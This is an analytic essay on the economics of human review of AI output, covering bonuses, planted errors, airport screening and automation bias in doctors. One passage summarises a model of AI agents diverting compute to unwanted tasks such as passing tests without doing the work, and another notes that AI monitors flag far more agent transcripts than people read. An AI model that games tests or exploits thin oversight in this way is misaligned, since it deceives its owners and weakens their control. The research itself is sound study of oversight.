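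Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to keep a human reviewer. If the insurer covers every loss and charges the same premium with or without a reviewer, the firm saves $3 a case by dropping even a check that would otherwise have paid for itself. An insurer that can verify the check has reason to lower the premium by $1.80 a case if it covers only the firm's private loss, or by $6 if the firm is liable for everything. Only the $6 discount exceeds the $3 saving, so insurance does little to preserve the check unless the law already makes the firm liable for the harm. The insurer also needs good records of AI failures to set the discount, and many firms don't have them.

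Catalini and colleagues expect some AI companies to sell guaranteed results and pay when the AI fails, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". The company would then bear the customer's loss, so it would have a reason to check the AI's work. Making it pay for harm to third parties would still require a law.

Customers can also pay for the check. In the example, an extra $1.20 a case would cover it, and a buyer who would suffer from the errors should be willing to pay that. This works poorly when the buyer and the victim are different people. For instance, advertisers pay for a social media platform, but its users see the threats. Buyers also have trouble telling a real check from a nominal one. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could create a "lemons" market, in which cheaper unchecked work drives out checked work.

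These remedies are hardest to apply when many firms together create a risk that none could create alone. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents use some of their computing power for tasks the owners don't want, such as passing a test without doing the work behind it. Prices limit this to some extent. When agents divert more computing power, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, so the remaining useful AI work earns more profit. The agents in the model care partly about profit, which gives them a reason to divert less.

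But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm at once. Each firm's contribution to that risk is so small that the firm ignores it. Even so, Pinter finds that spending more on verification does not necessarily leave people better off. If every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification, however, can leave people better off.

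A rule that only requires more review could therefore achieve less than intended, if real AI agents respond to profit as the ones in the model do. The size of the problem is unknown. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. Those answers help illustrate the model but are poor evidence about actual firms.

### What managers say about human review

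Managers say they want human review. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm needed more capacity for entry-level work over the long term. About half the firms, chosen at random, got a version with standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, and the rest got one with tasks that need judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations.

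The managers then rated how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The average was 4.32 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 higher for complex ones. The difference is small partly because the scale stops at 5. Managers at firms that already used more kinds of AI rated review as slightly more important. These ratings therefore don't suggest that experience with AI makes managers indifferent to checking, though other differences between the firms could explain the pattern.

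Task complexity had a larger effect on hiring. Managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee at an average of 3.21 out of 5 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. Many seem willing to give routine work to AI while still wanting a person to look at the results.

The ratings can't show whether firms will pay for that person. The question included no price, and a manager can sincerely call review very important and still remove a check that costs $3 and saves the firm $1.80. The managers also didn't have to say how many results a person would examine, or whether that person could reject any, so a high rating is compatible with nominal review. Rost and Stephany point out that answers about a hypothetical case do not show what firms would do in reality. About 12% of the firms they contacted are in the final sample, and large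 firms are over-represented. The question also covered the firm's entry-level work in general and did not single out decisions whose errors harm outsiders, where the firm has least reason to keep a check.

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced employees, partly because someone has to judge its output. But in response to a separate question, only 10% expected an increase over the next two years, while 25% expected a decrease and the rest expected no effect. Existing staff could review the output, but they would have to do it alongside their current work.

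## Why does a more accurate AI make human checking harder to sustain?

A firm that keeps its human reviewers still has to get them to look closely at each case. This gets harder as the AI improves, because the firm can see reviewers' results but not their attention, and careless reviewers' results become almost as good as careful ones'. Suppose the AI is right in 99% of cases and an attentive reviewer catches 60% of its errors. Out of 1,000 cases, the attentive reviewer gets 996 right on average, and a colleague who approves everything unread gets 990 right. Over 100 cases, the colleague has a 37% chance of making no mistakes, while the attentive reviewer has a 33% chance of making at least one.

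Economists call this a hidden-effort problem. Most jobs have one, but a reviewer, unlike most workers, can do nothing and still hand in good results, because the AI produced them.

### The price of attention

Suppose attention costs the reviewer $1 a case in time and effort, and the firm pays a bonus for each correct result. Attention changes the result only if the AI has erred and the reviewer notices, so it raises the chance of a bonus by 0.6p, where p is the AI's error rate. It is worth the reviewer's while only if

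bonus × 0.6p ≥ $1, or bonus ≥ $1/(0.6p)

| AI error rate | Bonus per correct result | Expected bonus per case | Bonuses paid per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $17 | $16 | $267 |
| 1% | $167 | $166 | $27,667 |
| 0.1% | $1,667 | $1,666 | $2.8 million |

The firm pays the bonus on almost every case, because almost every result would have been correct even without a check. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer spends $167 worth of attention for each error caught, while the firm pays $27,667. The difference is a windfall for the reviewer and costs society nothing. But the firm bases its decision on what it pays, so it will drop the check unless an error costs it more than $27,667. The firm could try to recover the windfall by cutting the reviewer's salary, but it can't cut the salary below zero.

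### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, when attention costs too much, a firm may rationally forgo combining people and AI even if that would give the best results. The firm may instead hold back from adopting advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

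A firm might choose a less reliable AI because it can offer human checkers a smaller bonus for attention. If the AI errs on 1.2% of cases instead of 1%, the bonus falls from $167 to $139. The table shows the firm's expected cost per case, including bonuses and uncaught errors.

| Firm's loss per error | 1% AI alone | 1% AI with attentive reviewer | 1.2% AI with attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
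| $10,000 | $100 | $206 | $186 |
| $30,000 | $300 | $286 | $282 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $566 | $618 |

On these numbers, the worse AI is cheapest only when an error costs between about $27,000 and $35,000, and then only by a small margin. Below that range the AI alone is cheapest, and most errors in moderation or claims review probably cost the firm far less than $27,000.

A more accurate AI can improve results even if the reviewer stops paying attention. An attentive reviewer removes 60% of errors, so the AI's error rate must fall by more than 60% to make up for the lost attention. If it falls from 10% to 1% as the reviewer stops paying attention, the final error rate drops from 4% to 1%. But if it falls only from 2% to 1%, the final error rate rises from 0.8% to 1%.

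Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time among projects. As the AI improves, the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. Total output rises as long as the worker judges the AI's ability correctly. A worker who overrates the AI reduces effort too much, and over some range a better AI then lowers total output.

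The firm can also make attention cheaper. Cachon says in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", and that anything that makes inspection faster or easier helps. If a better screen layout cuts the cost of attention from $1 to 10 cents, the bonus at a 1% error rate falls from $167 to $17.

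An AI with predictable weaknesses would help even more. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of all cases, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the cases, where its error rate is 10%. The firm then needs human checkers to be attentive only in that tenth, at an expected cost of $16 a case, or $1.60 averaged over all cases. It catches as many errors as before for about a hundredth of the money. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reach a similar division of work in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The best policy they find lets the AI decide where it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people, who therefore never see the AI's confident mistakes.

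AI can raise the bonus needed to keep reviewers careful, even when its error rate stays the same. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. Suppose a careful review takes $5 worth of effort and a careless one $4, and AI cuts these to $4 and $1. Both are easier, but the careful review now takes $3 more in effort than the careless one, up from $1, so the bonus for careful work has to triple. Some firms in the model then stop paying for care and redesign the job around low effort and low pay, even where careful work would create more value in total.

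Employees who keep jobs that require care may earn more as AI becomes more accurate. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, show that better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed when the employee shirks, so the employer must pay more to prevent shirking.

### Can a cleverer bonus help?

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) examines whether any other payment based on accuracy would work better than a flat bonus for each correct result. In its model, a reviewer chooses an effort level between 0 and 1. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and full effort catches them all. Each additional unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last. The reviewer knows the AI's error rate and the payment rule, and cares only about money and effort. Payments can't be negative, and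 they depend only on which results were correct and on chance.

Their first theorem covers linear rules, such as a fixed sum per correct result, and reviewers who don't mind risk. To keep effort above a given level, the firm's expected payment per case must be at least

C/p

where C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. When p falls to a tenth, the minimum payment rises tenfold, as in the bonus table. Random spot checks don't solve this. A case that the firm picks at random is usually one the AI got right, so a reviewer who read nothing passes the check.

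The second theorem covers every rule under which an extra correct result never lowers the reviewer's pay. That includes prizes for perfect records, accuracy thresholds and comparisons with other reviewers. For reviewers who don't mind risk, the minimum is now

C × log(1/p)

This grows far more slowly. As the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold while log(1/p) only triples. It still grows without limit, and faster if reviewers dislike risk.

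The second theorem is weaker than it looks because its proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, whereas a firm can change its rule as the AI improves. At a 1% error rate, the firm could pay $329 for every batch of 100 cases without a mistake. An attentive reviewer earns that 67% of the time and an inattentive one 37%, so attention raises the expected payment by about $100 a batch, just enough to cover its cost. The expected payment is about $2.20 a case, compared with $166 under the flat bonus. At a 0.1% error rate, paying about $3,300 for every 1,000 cases without a mistake works equally well, also at about $2.20 a case.

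But the firm has to find out whether all 1,000 results were correct before it can award the prize, and a firm that could check them cheaply would have little need for the reviewer. So as the AI improves, the firm must either pay more per case or verify more cases for each payment.

### Giving people the last word

Authority, like money, can motivate people. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines whether a firm should let an employee or an AI make the final decision. One of its examples is a hiring manager who works with an AI that filters job applicants.

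The firm in the model has to choose among several options without knowing what each is worth. One option is best for the firm and another is best for the employee. The AI learns the value of every option with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The employee learns these values with probability e, which rises with effort. The employee gains b from their own favourite option and a share β of b from the firm's favourite. The employee's favourite gives the firm a share α of what the firm would gain from its own favourite.

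The employee works until a little more effort would cost more than it brings in, which gives two conditions:

- If the employee decides: marginal cost of effort = (1 − Eβ) × b
- If the AI decides: marginal cost of effort = (1 − E) × b

An employee's knowledge always matters when the employee decides, because they can choose their own favourite over the AI's suggestion, but when the AI decides, that knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing. Employees therefore work at least as hard when they decide as when the AI does. A better AI reduces effort under both arrangements, because a higher E lowers the right-hand side of each condition. Athey and colleagues describe the risk that people "fall asleep at the wheel", and Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea on 181 recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

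The next table shows the firm's payoff as a share of the best possible payoff when α = 0.9, β = 0.5, b = 1 and the effort cost is e²/2.

| Chance the AI knows (E) | Employee's e if in charge | Employee's e if AI in charge | Firm's payoff, employee in charge | Firm's payoff, AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | – | 90% | – |
| 45% | 78% | 55% | 80% | 72% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 86% | 84% |
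| 95% | 53% | 5% | 92% | 95% |

When E is 80%, the AI is more likely than the employee to know the answer, but the firm does better with the employee in charge. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey said leaving people in charge "motivates them to pay attention". The firm would do even better without the AI, but the example exaggerates this advantage because the employee always finds the answer when working alone.

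Handing authority to the AI is always the best choice once E is at least as large as α. The employee's favourite option is then worth no more to the firm than the AI's chance of finding the best one. If E is smaller than α, the AI should decide only if

(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ effort with the employee in charge / effort with the AI in charge

At 80%, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 3, so the employee should decide. The case for letting the AI decide is stronger if the employee's aims differ more from the firm's, or if having authority makes little difference to how hard the employee works.

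Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types by who decides and whether the firm wants the most capable AI it can get.

| | Firm wants a better AI | Firm wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides** | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| **Person decides** | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is so good that human effort hardly matters. Augmentation AI is weaker and works with people who share the firm's aims and don't reduce their effort much as the AI improves. A firm chooses unreliable AI, which is less capable than the AI it could have had, when the AI should decide but people still need to work hard on whatever it can't settle. Antagonistic AI, which managers seem unlikely to choose deliberately, sometimes recommends options the employee particularly dislikes, so the employee works harder to avoid having to accept them.

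The model fits a hiring manager better than a content moderator. A hiring manager cares about the choice because they have to work with whoever gets the job, while a moderator gains little from which posts stay up. When this personal gain, b, is small, authority gives people little reason to work. In the basic model, as in the one by Ide and Talamàs, the AI also always detects its own failures, so the employee's answer can be used instead. The AI can recommend a worse option only in the extension that covers antagonistic AI.

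### Planted errors

Attention is expensive to reward because real errors are rare, so the firm can add some of its own. A seeded error is a case with a known mistake that the firm has planted in the reviewer's queue. Suppose the firm seeds 2% of cases and pays only for the planted errors that the reviewer catches. Attention then pays off if

0.02 × 0.6 × bonus ≥ $1

A bonus of about $83 for each planted error caught is enough to cover the cost of the reviewer's attention, which is $1 a case. The reviewer earns the bonus on 1.2% of cases, so the expected payment is also about $1 a case. The required bonus is the same whether the AI's error rate is 10% or 0.1%. The reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones, so they have to look for both.

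Planted errors also expose a reviewer who approves everything without looking, because that reviewer catches none of them. Over 500 cases with ten planted errors, an attentive reviewer has only a one in 10,000 chance of missing all ten.

Yin and colleagues prove a general version of this and call the planted cases "sentinel tasks". The reviewer's effort depends on the share of sentinel tasks multiplied by the value of the bonus. In the simplest case effort equals that product, so the firm can use fewer sentinel tasks and get the same effort if it raises the bonus in proportion.

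They tested the scheme in simulations of data labelling, in which people correct an AI's labels and a statistician uses the results to estimate a quantity. One simulation estimated how many Americans approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, and the other concerned protein structure. With sentinel tasks and a matching choice of which items to label, the firm reached the same precision for about 80% less money in the first simulation and about 70% less in the second. The scheme still beat the alternatives when the simulated labellers responded to pay only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the firm expected. No real people took part, so the savings depend on people responding to money roughly as the model assumes.

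The model also leaves out false alarms, but the bonus has to account for them. Otherwise, a reviewer could stop every case without reading it, catch all the planted errors and earn $1.67 a case. The firm therefore has to deduct money for each good case stopped. At a 1% error rate, a deduction of $1.75 is enough to make this strategy unprofitable.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have planted errors for at least two decades. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to proposals for radar monitors and factory inspectors that were already familiar in 1964. Maguire and Dunn wrote a plan to test the idea for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a scanner that detected explosives automatically. Its operators had to tell real bombs from harmless bags that set off the alarm, which is close to the job of checking an AI.

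Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. This makes threats appear more often, which helps because people miss more of them when they are rare. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. The software records each screener's hit rate, and at many airports, under EU rules, a screener who falls below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work. The risk of being taken off the job for a while therefore gives screeners an incentive to catch threats without an $83 bonus.

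The scores can reveal lapses that would not show up in ordinary results. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes of heavy workload, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on.

Screeners sometimes recognise the false images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from a European airport where the hit rate was 88%. They judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed something no terrorist would do. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray but only 8% of those showing bags and suitcases.

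In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated how much such flaws inflate the scores. They showed the 600 images, mixed with images that contained no threat, to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, and about one planted image in six had this flaw. The researchers estimate that without it, the airport's miss rate on planted threats would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Airports can reduce this small effect by planting threats in moderately full bags.

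It is much less certain whether the scores predict the detection of real threats. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't compare the scores with actual detection rates. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* calls the reliability and validity of the scores "still poorly researched and not confirmed".

### Where planted errors fall short

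Recognisable planted errors are more of a problem when the firm pays a bonus for each one. If reviewers can spot half of them at a glance, only about 1% of the remaining cases contain one. The bonus must then double to about $165 to keep reviewers attentive to those cases, and the firm also pays it for the obvious errors. The expected payment rises from $1 to about $2.64 a case. If reviewers recognise every planted error, they have no reason to look at anything else.

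Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes that the AI made and somebody corrected. These look natural, but a very accurate AI makes few of them, and the collection leaves out every mistake that nobody noticed. A reviewer could therefore do well on the planted errors and still miss the ones that everyone misses.

New planted errors can be expensive to make. An airport can project one stored image of a gun onto thousands of bags, but a false insurance claim needs an invented customer, consistent documents and a plausible history. If each false claim costs $50 to make and can be used only once, planting them in 2% of cases raises the cost of attention from $1 to $2 a case. If a reviewer approves a false claim, the firm also has to withdraw it before anyone pays it.

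Scores on planted errors can also hide a loss of skill if reviewers always have the AI's help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker and need practice to stay skilled. With a better checker, the organisation has less reason to provide that practice. In the paper's numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is running. When it first fails, staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% in the organisation with the weaker checker. To detect the loss of skill before a failure, a firm would have to test its reviewers with the checker switched off.

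Bonuses do not give reviewers more time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this point with an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

The volume problem is extreme at companies that develop AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' activity a week, and that people read about 50. A flaw planted at random in the agents' work would almost never reach a person, so it would mainly test the AI monitors.

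Planted errors also can't keep human review worth its cost once real errors become rare enough. With planted errors, attentive review still costs $1 a case, but as the AI improves, the reviewer catches fewer real errors for the same money. At a 1% error rate, the firm pays $167 for each real error caught, which is worthwhile if an error costs it $300. At 0.1%, it pays $1,667, and a firm that loses only $300 per error will drop even an attentive reviewer.

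## How well do people check the work of AI, and do they keep the skill?

A firm can pay reviewers to be attentive, but they can still follow the AI's wrong advice, and after years of relying on AI they may no longer be able to do the work alone. Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a reviewer's answer with a known diagnosis. In the experiments, people often accepted wrong advice and also often ignored good advice. The evidence that people lose skill is weaker, and researchers disagree about it.

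### Three ways to approve a bad claim

Suppose an AI recommends paying a claim for five nights in hospital, and the human reviewer approves it even though a letter in the file shows that the patient went home after two. This is automation bias if the reviewer read the letter but trusted the AI over it. It is complacency if the reviewer never opened the letter because the AI had been right for months. It is a decline in vigilance, which could have happened without any AI, if the reviewer opened the letter but no longer took in the dates after two hours of similar files.

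A rest break would help the tired reviewer but probably not the one who trusts the AI too much. A planted error could expose all three problems, but a manager who learns only that the reviewer missed it won't know which problem to fix.

The oldest relevant research is on vigilance. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and occasionally took a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour.

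In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people who flew simulated aircraft with an automated aid. People made errors of omission when they missed a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission when they followed a wrong prompt although their instruments contradicted it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that even professional pilots had error rates of around 55% in scenarios where they could have checked the necessary information. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and her colleagues as arguing that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into looking for other information.

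Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They concluded that the two overlap, and that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the review, experts showed automation bias too, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

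In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

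*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who got AI advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who got error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points on average.

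No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. There was also no untrained group, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis. The trial shows only that the course did not prevent the effect.

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

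| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The effect could be larger or smaller in a clinic. Radiologists may take more care when a real patient is waiting for the result, but real AI products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so radiologists may trust them more.

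AI can do similar damage by missing something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This is better evidence of harm than the mammogram ratings, because the same readers also worked without AI. But ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

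These doctors were making diagnoses with AI advice, but a more typical reviewing job is to read something the AI has written and approve it. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review them. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught missing information about as often as false statements. This suggests that the 60% catch rate used for the attentive reviewer in the examples so far may be too high.

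Doctors resist wrong advice more often in some settings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong reading in only a quarter of cases, but 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which counts against the idea that doctors simply adopt whatever a chatbot writes. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors would have caught, which is what matters for a human check.

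Some of the problem would exist without AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A junior doctor who reads a senior colleague's opinion before looking at a scan presumably faces a similar risk.

Accepting the AI's work unread can also be a sensible choice for the worker. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone or hand it to an AI, and who decides how carefully to check the result. With the paper's default values, the worker gets 75% of tasks right alone and the AI gets 65% right. For a worker of average speed who is poor at spotting errors, handing over every task and checking nothing saves effort worth 2.5 units and adds 1.4 units of losses from extra failures, so the worker is better off. The employer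 is worse off, because a failure harms it nearly twice as much as it harms the worker. A worker of the same speed who is good at spotting errors does check, and gets about 80% right. Warning the first worker about automation bias wouldn't help, because the worker in this model isn't biased.

### When people ignore good advice

People also reject AI advice that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated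 Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and other work suggests that training and a better workflow increase the benefit.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI improves, it becomes the better of the two at more tasks. The experiments used older AI systems, so the average is a poor guide to any current product, though the pattern probably still holds.

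Some human-AI pairs are more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) achieved this in image classification by combining human and machine judgements statistically. Combining judgements helps less when the human and the machine tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains how a second opinion from an AI can make a decision worse. People tend to treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both may rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor might start out thinking a patient is as likely as not to have a disease. A blood test multiplies the odds of disease by four and a physical examination divides them by three, which gives odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. An AI that has seen only the blood test then reports that the disease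 is likely. If the doctor treats this report as new evidence, the blood test is counted twice and the odds rise to 16 to 3, or an 84% chance. A doctor who treats patients once the chance reaches 80% would now treat this one by mistake, even though the AI read the test correctly.

In their model, the effect of AI advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from using it badly. The best arrangement depends on how much the human's information overlaps with the AI's:

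- If the overlap is small, the person should use the AI from the start. Once the AI is good enough, it should decide alone.
- If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person worse and is better withheld. A stronger one improves the person's decisions, and a stronger one still should decide alone.
- If the overlap is large, the person should decide alone until the AI is better, and then the AI should. There is no stage at which they should work together.

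All three end with the AI working alone, but only because AI keeps improving in the model while people never get better at using it. The model also counts only the quality of decisions and leaves out explanations, appeals and the reviewer's other jobs.

Sánchez offers a simpler explanation for the mixed results: AI helps most when a person can check its output easily. Nobody has tested this directly. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, AI can put a box around a possible growth and the doctor can look at that spot. In a trial with 685 patients, this raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a written diagnosis, by contrast, takes nearly as much thought as making one.

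How well people check AI also depends on their working conditions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have helped less than many designers hoped, and Amin and colleagues cite studies in which they may have increased over-reliance. Other information about the case can help more. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which information about the patient's background improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

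### The irony of automation

Loss of skill is a separate problem from automation bias, because a reviewer who misses errors due to automation bias may still be able to do the job well without the AI. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how skill is lost in automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the ordinary work and leave a human operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator then faces the hardest situations without the daily practice that used to prepare people for them, and gets even less practice as the automation improves.

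Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who supervise AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". It isn't obvious that they are right, because reviewing is also a kind of practice. It depends on whether people still think through the problem when they approve an AI's work. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library ended up worse at reading and debugging code on their own. But those programmers were learning something new, so they had no established skill to lose.

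Budzyń and colleagues (2025) ran the study that people cite most often for loss of skill. Four Polish endoscopy centres had introduced AI for colonoscopy, but doctors there still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations without AI from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

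Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The patients may have differed, for instance if doctors used the AI for those they thought most likely to have adenomas. The season or a longer trend could also have contributed. Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that the journal has since published a correction, which restored a variable missing from the analysis, and letters disputing that AI caused the decline. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to forget how to find an adenoma. A change of habit seems at least as likely. For example, doctors may have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI helping.

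A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who used AI for colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The researchers followed the doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away, and measured the share that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

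| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse afterwards than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

This result is weaker evidence against the Polish one than it looks. For the experienced doctors, it is statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If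 so, the Polish result is a concern for a firm whose AI fails without warning, because its reviewers will have been using the AI until it failed. The Norwegian result is somewhat reassuring for a firm that plans to give up the AI for good.

### Why rarer failures call for more practice

Singh and colleagues express Bainbridge's irony as a mathematical model in which a firm decides how much of the work to pass through a person and how much to leave to the AI. The person is less productive than the AI, so involving them lowers output today. But when the AI fails, the firm needs the person's skill because they have to do the work alone.

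Skill grows in proportion to the share of work that passes through the person and to how often the AI fails, because failures give the person practice in working alone. It shrinks in proportion to the share left to the AI. Skill stays constant when growth and loss are equal, which gives

share needed = erosion rate / (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate)

A lower failure rate makes the denominator smaller, so the person has to take part in more of the work to stay as good as they are. The middle column of this table uses Bauer's rough numbers for radiology, an erosion rate of 0.45 and a learning rate of 0.40. The last column shows the results if checking a correct AI output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, which Bauer also considers.

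| AI failure rate | Share needed if only failures teach | Share needed if checking correct work also teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 63% |
| 10% | 92% | 67% |
| 1% | 99% | 69% |

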